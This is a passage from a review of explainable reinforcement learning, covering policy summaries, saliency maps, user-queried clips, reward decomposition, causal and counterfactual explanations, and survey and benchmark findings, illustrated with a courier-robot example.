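They then tested 147 people on two tasks. One agent prescribed drugs in an HIV simulator, with the disease and drug names disguised, and the other moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Participants studied a summary and predicted nine further actions.

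| Task | Summary for imitation | Summary for reward inference | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation and only one described inferring a goal, which is consistent with the summary for imitation working better. On the grid, some participants described inferring rewards and got 66% right, while others described imitating and got 27%, but the type of summary made no difference. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only the colours mattered.

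On average, people predicted fewer than half of the test actions correctly, while the simulated viewers, with a suitable summary, predicted 67% to 100% of the same actions. Choosing the better of two Pac-Man players is evidently much easier than predicting what either will do next, so success at choosing doesn't prove that a person can predict the players' actions.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

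Huber and colleagues combined summaries with saliency maps, which they made by tracing the network's output back through its layers. A summary shows what the agent does in various situations and a saliency map shows what it responds to, so the two might complement each other.

They trained three DQN agents to play Pac-Man with different rewards. One received the normal game score, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Each of the 133 participants watched either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a green saliency overlay. Participants first described each agent's strategy in words and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. Then they compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them.

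Huber, Weitz and colleagues summarise the results in a later extended abstract of the same title. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the objects than people who saw random clips, and were more satisfied. Without saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of the main results, though there were positive trends. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the maps seemed to help people describe strategies, and with random clips, they seemed to help people compare agents.

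Most participants never mentioned the maps when they justified their answers. One didn't know whether it was better for an agent to "look" around the board or to concentrate on a small area, and the maps don't show which is better. The maps did help some people realise that the agent relied on Pac-Man's position, but the clips were more useful for recognising goals, such as the power pills.

Huber and colleagues also point out that experimenters studying local explanations always have to choose which states to explain. In their study, this choice mattered more than the saliency maps. Experimenters who pick revealing states by hand may therefore credit the explanation with an effect that comes partly from their choice of states.

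### Letting the viewer ask

In all of these methods, the designer decides what is worth seeing. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) object in *ASQ-IT* that this answers the researcher's questions instead of the user's. Their system lets people request clips. Like Hayes and Shah's method, it relies on expert-defined predicates, but it returns videos instead of a sentence.

In pilot studies, people typed their requests freely, and the results were too vague to search for ("The Frog can jump longer"). The final version has drop-down menus for how a clip should start, how it should end and what should hold in between. The software translates the choices into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. A customer who wants to see the courier robot get from the junction to the door undamaged would in effect enter

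junction ∧ undamaged ∧ X(undamaged U door)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple device that reads a recording one state at a time. It reads forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where the clip begins.

Amitai and colleagues tested whether 40 people without training in logic could use the menus, which allowed 30,000 different queries for a simulated highway. On four of the six multiple-choice questions, about 90% of answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip or from confusing "behind" with "in front of".

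In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find what triggered a fault planted in a simulated car. In one version, the car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five used a list of 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Amitai and colleagues report that the ASQ-IT group performed better, and they saw its members form hypotheses and test them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the first author sat in on every session. The observation that users tested their hypotheses is more persuasive, because a fixed summary gives people little opportunity to check a guess.

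Letting users choose the clips can also mislead them, because they see only the outcomes they ask for. One student asked for clips that ended in a certain lane to find out whether the car could get there, and the interviewer had to explain that the system never shows failed attempts. Similarly, a customer who asks for trips that start on the ice and end in damage will see only damage, even though four in five crossings go well.

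### The same clip, three reasons

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanation methods by the question each one answers. HIGHLIGHTS shows which moments are most informative and what the agent does in them, while ASQ-IT shows what the agent does in situations the user specifies. Neither explains why a behaviour occurs.

Suppose the customer gets her clip of the robot turning left onto the ice. The robot may not have detected the ice, it may have learned to prefer icy roads, or it may have accepted a 20% risk of damage to save a move. More clips could help her choose between these explanations, if she thinks of all three and knows which situations to ask for. Some researchers later paired summaries with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into parts such as delivery and damage, so viewers would have less to guess.

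## The third generation: reasons, causes and alternatives

When the robot turns left onto the ice, a customer who expected it to take the dry road wants to know why it didn't. She doesn't want to hear everything that led up to the turn. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. He thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who know a system best are poorly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

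### Why this rather than that

Miller's main finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but it doesn't help if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, "to deliver the parcel" explains why the robot drove on from the junction but not why it took the left road rather than the other, because both lead to the customer's door.

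A foil also shortens the answer, because the explainer can leave out everything that is the same for both roads, such as the weight of the parcel.

Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that not all why-questions have a foil. In their view, people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and a good answer to those traces an unbroken chain of causes. An engineer who wants to know how the robot came to drive on ice may be asking a question of this kind. When a question does have a foil, the machine still has to identify it, either by asking the person or by guessing what she would have considered normal.

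Miller draws three more lessons from the literature. People expect one or two selected causes rather than all of them. They treat an explanation as part of a conversation, so a good one depends on what the listener already knows. They also find causes more convincing than probabilities, which makes decisions in an MDP harder to explain, because a 20% risk is part of the reason for the decision.

He also remarks that a persuasive explanation may gain someone's trust better than the true cause would. That conflicts with faithfulness. A customer deciding whether to send a vase by robot needs the true cause, even if it is unpersuasive.

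### Splitting a value by kind of reward

A Q-value can't answer a question about a trade-off because it has already added everything up. Designers often build the reward from separate items, though. A program for the video game Dota 2, for instance, received a sum of more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent the items separately, and it learns a Q-value for each kind of reward c. The parts add up to the usual Q-value, so two actions a₁ and a₂ can be compared part by part:

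Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

For the courier robot, the comparison looks like this:

| Kind of reward | Left (icy) | Right (dry) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.0 | 6.4 | +1.6 |
| Movement | −1.0 | −1.8 | +0.8 |
| Damage | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.6 | +0.4 |

This answers the customer's question directly, since the two advantages together outweigh the expected damage.

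With ten or more kinds of reward, such a table becomes hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It has two parts:

1. Add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action. At the junction this gives 2.0.
2. Take the advantages in order of size until their sum exceeds that figure. Delivery alone (1.6) is too little, and delivery plus movement (2.4) is enough, so the explanation needs both.
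3. Remove the smallest of the selected advantages, which leaves 1.6, and find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the remainder. Damage (2.0) does, which shows why the robot's choice depended on both advantages.

Here the explanation is as long as the full table. If the chance of damage were only 10%, the disadvantage would shrink to 1.0, delivery alone would outweigh it, and the explanation would no longer include movement.

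The idea resembles the explanations that Khan and colleagues computed for known MDPs, but those never mentioned disadvantages. The newer version uses the agent's own estimates of the disadvantages and shows the reader the largest ones.

### Parts that don't fit together

Researchers split rewards into parts to make agents learn faster before they used reward decomposition for explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that two of the existing learning methods could produce misleading parts.

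One of them, HRA, trains each part as if its own reward were the only one that mattered:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

Suppose the courier robot can also wait at the junction without penalty. The delivery part is then calculated as if the robot will take the left road after waiting, which is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The damage part is calculated as if it will stay off the ice, for a loss of 0, and the movement part as if it will never move again, also for 0. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 6.4, more than the 5.0 for turning left. The robot waits, repeats the same calculation on the next step, and never delivers the parcel.

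Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs. An HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its parts predicted reward from both the treasure and some extra gold, although taking the route to one ruled out the other.

Their own method, drQ, makes all parts assume the same next action, the one with the highest total:

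Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ = arg max Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.0, and the robot turns left. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in a table, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, every part converges to its correct value for the best policy. For neural networks, their evidence is only experimental. In Cliffworld, the parts learned by the network version nearly matched the true values, while HRA's stayed far from them.

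The second older method, a variant of the learning algorithm SARSA, has a subtler problem because it learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random actions the agent takes to explore. Its estimates for a courier robot would therefore include some accidental trips into the river, even if the engineers switched off the random actions before deploying the robot.

The parts proved useful for finding faults. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small rocket, designers had added extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide learning by encouraging the agent to fly slowly and stay close to the pad. The trained agents landed safely, but the explanations showed that these extra rewards governed nearly all their decisions. The penalty for crashing hardly counted, even just above the ground. The researchers also noticed large positive values for rewards that could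 only be negative, which the sum of the parts would have hidden. They traced these values to early errors from the training software that later updates had amplified. However, the people who found these faults were experts examining their own agents, not customers.

### Reward bars for mere mortals

The same group at Oregon State University tested a wider audience. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple battle game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points, and they predicted each attack before seeing it. One group got no explanation, while the others got saliency maps, bars for six kinds of reward, or both.

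The saliency maps were more specific than most of those for Atari agents. The software changed a meaningful property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, rather than blurring pixels. It also made separate maps for each reward bar.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

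The two explanations also led people to notice different things. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent maximised its long-term score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, though it never seemed to do so if it had another option. The agent had learned with SARSA, so its value estimates still reflected the random attacks on friends it had made during training. These eight had found a real flaw in the estimates, but someone who read the bars as a forecast would have expected penalties that didn't occur.

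The prediction results were less encouraging. No group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions, and on some of them all four groups did no better than random guessing. On three others, participants who saw both explanations were the least accurate and those who saw none were the most accurate. Participants with both seemed to try to account for everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" happened to work. They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Explanations that help people describe an agent afterwards can evidently make its next move harder to predict.

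### Bars together with clips

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Saliency maps had added little to such summaries, and the researchers hoped reward bars would be easier to interpret.

They trained four cars for a simulated highway and three Pac-Man agents, each with different priorities. One car, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for staying in the rightmost lane. After screening, 127 people judged the cars and 159 the Pac-Man agents. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. The situations they saw were chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Participants who were shown bars saw still images, while the others watched short videos.

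Reward bars improved people's answers in both environments, whichever way the software had chosen the situations. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only people who had no bars. With bars, the choice of situations made no significant difference overall. It may have helped in close cases, such as whether the fast car cared more about speed or about changing lanes:

| Correct answers on speed against lane changes | Random situations | HIGHLIGHTS |
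|---|---|---|
| Videos without bars | 18% | 26% |
| Images with bars | 44% | 55% |

This comparison is weak evidence at most, because the researchers picked it for how close the two rewards were and the margins of error are wide. Participants' confidence and satisfaction didn't match their performance. On the highway, these ratings were the same in all four groups, even though the groups with bars gave more correct answers.

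The bars helped partly because the test asked participants which reward the agent valued more, and the bars display almost exactly that. Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task. Still, the answer isn't always obvious from the rewards themselves. A Pac-Man agent with equal weights on all rewards earned less from a normal pill than from anything else it could eat, but it concentrated on normal pills because there were so many of them.

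Septon and colleagues write that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making, unlike a saliency map made after training. Their agents learned with HRA and choose actions by adding up the parts shown in the bars, so the bars are faithful to what drove each choice. However, they can be wrong about what will follow. The courier robot waits at the junction because of its delivery bar of 6.4, but it never makes the delivery.

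### When the rewards will arrive

Reward bars show what an agent expects, but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, therefore split the Q-value by time step. For each action, their network outputs the reward it expects now, the reward it expects one step later, and so on for N steps, with one last number for everything beyond. Each entry includes its discount, so the list adds up to the Q-value. For the courier robot, the lists are:

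| | Now | One step later | Two steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (icy) | −3.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Right (dry) | −1.0 | −0.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

The customer can see that the left road costs more at first and pays off sooner.

The network learns such lists with an extension of Q-learning. Halfway along the dry road, the list contains −1 for the robot's next move and 8 for the delivery after that. From the junction, both are one step further away, so the training rule multiplies them by 0.8, shifts them one place along the list and puts the reward for the first move in front, which gives −1, −0.8 and 6.4. Towers and colleagues first trained the network only on the total, but it didn't learn the correct entries, so they compare the lists entry by entry.

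They didn't have to train their agents from scratch but could retrain existing DQN agents for three Atari games. In the run for which they report scores, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals (399 against 387 points in Breakout, for example). Training ran about 10% slower.

In Space Invaders, the lists showed that the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can hit an alien. In Seaquest, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward a little sooner, and after that there was no difference, so doing nothing only caused a short delay. They also made separate saliency maps for individual entries in the lists. In one Breakout frame, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. An ordinary map, made for the total, would mix the two. These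 are all the researchers' own demonstrations, and they didn't measure whether the lists help anyone else.

Towers and colleagues also interpret the entries as the agent's confidence. If a reward is always either 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.7 means a 70% chance of getting it. This interpretation works for these Atari agents because DQN clips their rewards, but it doesn't work for the junction. The −3.0 for the left road is an average of −1 for a safe crossing and −11 for a damaging one, and a robot that always lost exactly 3 points would produce the same entry. Splitting the list by kind of reward as well, which Towers and colleagues suggest for future work, would separate the move (−1) from the damage (−2). Even then, −2 could mean a 20% risk of losing 10 points or a 2% risk of losing 100.

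### From an action to its goal

Neither way of splitting a value shows how an action brings about its reward. The connection is easy to guess for a left turn, but not when a player of the strategy game StarCraft II builds a supply depot and the goal is to destroy the enemy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue that people understand the world through causes and effects, and that explanations of agents should use them too.

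An action influence model represents the game as a graph whose nodes are variables, such as the number of workers, supply depots or barracks. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second, and each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the influence. For instance, the number of workers influences the number of depots when the agent builds a depot. The arrows end at the variables that earn reward, which are the enemy units and buildings destroyed. An equation gives the size of each influence. People draw the arrows, and the software fits the equations to the agent's stored experience during training.

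To answer a question such as "why build a supply depot?", the system finds the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows from it to the rewards. It reports only the first and last links of this chain, so the listener hears an immediate reason and a goal.

A "why not?" question needs a second chain. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The system uses its equations to estimate that barracks would have been the better choice if there had been three depots. It then compares the two cases and ignores every variable that is the same in both, which leaves one depot against three. The answer is that the agent prefers a supply depot because it needs more of them, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

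For the courier robot, a similar answer would be that it turned left to reach the door so that it could deliver the parcel. This is easy to follow, but unlike the reward bars, it doesn't show the trade-off between the ice and the delay.

A deeper problem is that the graph and its equations describe what actions do to the world, while the agent's reasons for choosing them lie in its policy. If one robot turns left because it follows blue signs and another because it has weighed the risks, both reach the door, so both would get the same explanation. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by testing whether their model can predict the agent's next action. It predicted correctly up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% in a simulation of a walking robot, because it doesn't handle continuous movements well. Accurate predictions make it more plausible that the agent pursues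 the stated goal, but, as with surrogate trees, they don't prove that the agent acts for that reason.

### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, 30 for each of four versions. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, chose "why" or "why not" questions about its actions, and read the answers next to the relevant part of the graph. Then they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so the maximum was 16.

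| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal, with only the main actions | 10.90 |
| Causal, with detailed actions added | 10.20 |
| One relevant variable, in a sentence template from Khan and colleagues | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always chose "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without an explanation had learned almost nothing useful from watching. The simpler causal explanation was significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanation (p = 0.034). The detailed version wasn't significantly better than either, which fits Miller's point that people prefer a few selected causes.

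Participants rated the simpler causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. They didn't rate them significantly higher for helping them understand, although their predictions were better. Trust didn't differ significantly on any of the four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust takes more interaction, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player. The second possibility would be good news, because an accurate explanation of a weak player shouldn't make people trust it.

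The study is among the better ones of its generation because it measured predictions instead of relying on ratings. But its setting was favourable, since the researchers had reduced the game to four actions and nine variables and could assume that simple linear equations were good enough. Most importantly, as they acknowledge, someone has to supply the causal graph in advance.

### Enabling the next action

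People tend to explain an agent's action by referring to a later action that it enables. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of their behaviour. Most of these referred to a future action that depended on the current one. For example, a player trains soldiers now in order to attack later.

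Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In an example from the paper, water from a storm enables ice to form the next day, and slipping on the ice causes an accident. For the courier robot, driving to the door enables it to hand over the parcel, and handing it over earns the reward.

The method adds the future action, called the distal action, to the causal explanation. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns which action typically follows. The method also represents the agent's policy as a decision tree, so the explanation no longer rests only on a model of the game. In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, including a search and rescue task, the method led to better results than two baselines. However, the network and the tree are two more learned models that can be wrong about the agent. If the network predicts that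 the robot will hand over the parcel when it will drive on, the explanation gives a plausible reason that isn't the robot's.

### Learning the graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes the need to draw the arrows by hand. It discovers the causal graph from the data the agent gathers in training, and uses the same model to help train the policy. In another StarCraft II task, where the agent has to produce soldiers called marines, the discovered chain showed that the agent builds supply depots because they allow it to build barracks and provide enough supplies for the marines.

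The learned graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers earn money in this game. The paper attributes this to the agent having explored too little of what happens when it builds more workers. An expert drawing the graph would have included the arrow, wrongly suggesting that the agent had this experience. The learned graph is therefore worse for someone who wants to understand the game, but the missing arrow is a useful clue for someone debugging the agent.

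People still prepare much of what the method learns from. The game has hundreds of variables, too many for causal discovery, so the researchers limited the agent to large-scale decisions about what to build and wrote simple rules for everything else, such as where to place the barracks. The method learns the arrows between variables, but the researchers still had to choose which variables to include. If no one had included ice among the courier robot's variables, the method could not have added it to the graph, however much data it had.

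### What would have had to be different

The comparison of one supply depot with three already contains a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes how researchers use such statements in supervised learning, where a model assigns a label to an input. For example, if an AI system rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know what to change so that the next one succeeds. A good counterfactual changes as little as possible, and only in ways that could occur in practice.

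At the junction, the two roads are worth the same when the chance of damage is 24%, so a counterfactual explanation would be that the robot would go right if the risk were above 24%. This is short, needs no knowledge of Q-values, and shows the customer that the decision was close, since the actual risk is 20%. A semifactual explanation, which tells people what could have differed without changing the decision, would be that the robot would have turned left even at 23%.

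But the risk isn't the only thing that could have been different:

| What changes | Actual value | The robot goes right if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage on the ice | 20% | above 24% |
| Points deducted for damage | 10 | above 12 |
| Points for a delivery | 10 | below 7.5 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 | above 0.87 |

All four statements are true, but they are useful to different people. Someone who maintains the roads can act on the first, while a customer sending a vase might use the second to ask the fleet manager for a higher deduction. The last three describe a different robot, which engineers would have to retrain. There is also no neutral way to decide which change is smallest, because two points and four percentage points have no common scale. Whoever designs the explanation has to choose one.

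Gajcin and Dusparic explain that most methods for generating counterfactuals in supervised learning work similarly. The designer writes a formula that scores an altered input on whether it produces the desired output and how close it is to the original, and the software searches for the input with the best score. For a robot with a camera, the altered input would be a picture of the junction, and the search could easily find a scattering of changed pixels that flips the decision but doesn't look like any real road. A useful picture would have to show thicker ice and change nothing else.

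They argue that even a realistic picture may not be enough for an agent, because its decisions come in sequences and depend on its goals and plans. A rejected applicant can edit and resubmit the application, but a robot's situation changes only through its own actions and whatever happens around it. Suppose the robot would have gone right if it had stood on the opposite bank of a river, ten metres away. If the nearest bridge is twenty moves away, this counterfactual is of little practical use, even though the two positions are close on a map. Closeness for an agent should therefore take into account how many moves a change requires and how likely they are to succeed.

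A method that can alter only the camera picture may also miss reasons that lie in the robot's plans. If the robot turns right onto the dry road because it has to collect a second parcel there, the method may report that it would have gone left had there been less ice. The customer would then salt the icy road and see the robot go right again. She needed a counterfactual about the second parcel, which isn't in the picture. In other cases, the relevant change lies in the past, as when the robot would have avoided the junction altogether if it had left the depot by another gate.

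## What surveys and user tests revealed about the field

Third-generation researchers asked what people could do with an explanation, but each team mostly tested its own method in its own game. Around 2020, others began to review the field as a whole. Saulières could draw on twelve earlier reviews when writing his own.

### Four ways to sort the same methods

Puiutta and Veith (2020) classified explanations as local or global and as intrinsic or post-hoc, using categories from research on classifiers. These categories fit any machine learning model, so they leave out what is particular to agents. A saliency map that highlights the ice and a set of reward bars are both local explanations of the courier robot's left turn, but the map shows what the robot reacts to, while the bars show what it expects to gain and lose. This difference hardly matters for a classifier, which makes single decisions.

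In a 2022 survey, published in a journal in 2024, Milani, Topin and colleagues built their categories around reinforcement learning. The three categories cover the importance of input features, the agent's long-term behaviour, and the learning process and MDP, meaning the past experiences or parts of the decision problem that led to the behaviour. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz started from a general framework for causal explanation and sorted existing methods by whether they deal with the agent's perception or with its choice of action and the outcome. In their scheme, the map of the ice belongs under perception and the reward bars under action.

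Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. Under this scheme, the map and the bars both explain a single action, but the map uses feature importance and the bars use expected outcomes.

Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers, and researchers rarely measured whether people understood an explanation or preferred it to another. They wanted researchers to compare their methods with each other, as did Vouros in a 2022 review. Vouros also suggested a shared toolbox. Saulières makes the same demands in the October 2026 version of his survey, and also calls for a wider range of metrics and a proper user interface for each method.

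### What researchers have explained so far

A survey's categories affect which gaps it reveals. If the only categories are local and global, a field with plenty of both looks complete. Saulières also used a category between them, for sequences of interactions, and found almost nothing in it. The table compares his counts with those of Rachum and colleagues, who pooled his survey with those of Vouros and of Milani and colleagues. Percentages are shares of each column's total.

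| Explanation target | Saulières | Three surveys pooled |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 176 (63%) | 192 (59%) |
| A single action | 90 (32%) | 105 (32%) |
| A sequence or trajectory | 13 (5%) | 11 (3%) |
| The learning process | no category | 17 (5%) |
| The agent's objective | no category | 3 (1%) |

The columns differ partly because the pooled version covers more papers and has two more categories. Rachum and colleagues also judged for themselves which question each method mainly answers, and excluded work that mainly aims to build trust, verify safety or summarise policies. They used the 2025 version of Saulières's survey, which may be why their figure for sequences is lower than his. They don't explain how they counted papers that appear in more than one survey, so the pooled figures are not a reliable count of the field. The shares are more informative because they are similar in both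 columns.

Saulières's own figures also need care, because they add up to 279 although he puts only 238 papers directly within XRL. Some papers presumably count twice or come from neighbouring areas. He also files every readable policy under "policy", which makes the first row larger, even though a decision tree explains single actions as well. Most papers in that row are about readable policies, and most of these train the readable policy directly instead of copying a network. VIPER, the best-known method of the second generation, is therefore not typical of this work.

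He suspects that sequences get so little attention because XRL grew out of research on classifiers, where a method explains either one label or the whole model. This is plausible and fits the early reliance on saliency maps.

Of the 238 papers, 55 (23%) include a user study. The share was 22% in the sample of Milani and colleagues, but the two samples overlap and used different selection rules, so comparing them doesn't show whether user studies have become more common. The number of papers that compare their explanations with those of another XRL method is also 55. For most methods, then, nobody has published evidence that they help people or work better than an alternative.

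### Explaining a habit

Rachum and colleagues argue that people often want an agent's habits explained, and that none of the five targets in the table covers this. Suppose a music service with millions of songs plays the same one in answer to 10% of all requests. No single choice needs explaining, because there is nothing wrong with the song, and an explanation of the whole policy would cover every other song as well. They found no XRL survey or method that allows a user to specify a habit, such as playing this song so often, and ask for its cause.

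They take their idea of behaviour from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being a smoker means being likely to light a pipe in certain conditions. From this they derive four properties. A behaviour consists of actions, it recurs across episodes, it can be stronger or weaker, and it is limited to certain situations or certain kinds of action. Their formal definition is very short:

m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of all possible policies, and m is any function that gives each policy a number. The higher the number, the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. To measure tailgating, for example, a researcher could collect situations where the car ahead is close and average the probability, across them, that the agent does not slow down.

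The definition also covers contrasts. For a robot that picks its road at random with certain probabilities, the effect of ice on its choice could be

m(π) = π(left | icy) − π(left | dry)

The measure m distinguishes the two camera robots whose saliency maps had equally bright patches on the ice. If each robot turns left with the probability SARFA calculates from its Q-values, the robot that avoids ice turns left 60% of the time when the road is icy and 92% when it isn't, so m is −0.32. The robot that likes ice turns left 60% of the time when the road is icy and 17% when it isn't, so m is +0.43.

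A behaviour measure depends only on what the agent would do, not on what happens afterwards, so it can cover turning onto the ice but not getting damaged. Researchers can therefore calculate m from a fixed set of situations without running the robot, and work out how m would change if they adjusted any of the network's weights.

This makes it possible to apply existing methods to a behaviour. SVERL, which is based on Shapley values, could divide m among the input features instead of dividing the agent's return. A method by Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) searches for the smallest policy change that achieves a target return, and it could instead search for the smallest change that lowers m to a target level. A method by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) traces an agent's tendencies to single training steps. It compares the direction in which a step moved the network's weights with the direction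 that strengthens the behaviour. An engineer could use it to look for the experiences that made the robot avoid ice.

This would be a rare but incomplete explanation of how a behaviour came about, because the method covers only one round of training at a time. It might identify the unlucky trip that made the robot in the earlier example stop using the icy road, but it would not account for the safe crossings the robot missed in later rounds as a result.

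Rachum and colleagues have not built any of these adaptations. Their demonstration uses a simulated highway, where a car loses a point for a collision and earns up to 0.4 points per step for speed. The car first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping right. After about four million steps of training, it began to speed up and crashed more often. To measure this tendency, they picked six situations in which the car's action had led to a crash two steps later and averaged the probability of those actions. They explain, without needing a new method, that the car crashed because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

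The choice of situations is the weak point of the definition. If a researcher measures overtaking by whether the car changes lanes 20 metres behind another vehicle, a policy that does so at 10 metres will seem not to overtake. A policy may also act senselessly in situations it never encounters, and the measure would include those actions if the researcher picked one of those situations. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, which a single average can't easily express. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge all three problems and suggest remedies from other areas of research.

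The claim that nobody had defined behaviour as an explanation target seems fair if it means a formal definition. Others had come close informally. Hayes and Shah's robots could already describe when they take a given action, and Atrey and colleagues had defined behaviour in words. The formula comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers use such measures to search for agents that behave differently from each other. Its use in XRL is so far a proposal, and it is unknown whether explanations of habits help people understand agents better.

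### Scoring explanations without people

Saulières calls for better metrics. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations: tests in which experts carry out a real task, tests in which lay people carry out a simpler one, and formulas that need no participants. Formulas are by far the cheapest. In one test from Saulières's survey, an agent plays the board game Connect 4 while seeing only the squares that an explanation marks as important. If the agent still wins, the explanation has probably picked the right squares.

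*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a common set of formulas for evaluating explanations. It includes six games, a trained agent for each, and seven methods that score the importance of input features. Four of its formulas measure faithfulness. Two of these replace features with a fixed value, such as zero, and check how often the agent still picks the same action. If the explanation is right, replacing the important features should change the action, while replacing the unimportant ones should not. The other two add a little random noise to the features and measure how much the network's output changes.

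The results for cart-pole include these:

| Method | Important features hidden (lower is better) | Unimportant features hidden (higher is better) | Noise on important features (higher is better) | Noise on unimportant features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
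| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed themselves, clearly performs best when the test hides features. When the test adds noise instead, the features TabularSHAP ranks as unimportant affect the output more than those it ranks as important. TabularLIME shows the opposite pattern. Huber and colleagues had the same difficulty with Atari agents, where black patches and random noise led to different rankings.

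One likely reason is that setting a feature to zero doesn't always hide it. Cart-pole has four inputs: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. An angle of zero means the pole is upright, so the network still receives specific information about the angle.

The benchmark also favours methods that give features negative scores as well as positive ones. Because such scores can be ranked by raw value or by absolute value, Xiong and colleagues tried both and reported the better result. SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and they could not benefit from this choice.

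A fifth measure assesses stability as the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, when the input is changed slightly. Lower values are meant to be better, but a method that always gave the same explanation would get a perfect score. The explanation arguably should change when a small change in the input alters the agent's decision. For example, when the chance of damage on the ice rises from 23% to 25%, the courier robot switches roads, and a customer would expect a different reason.

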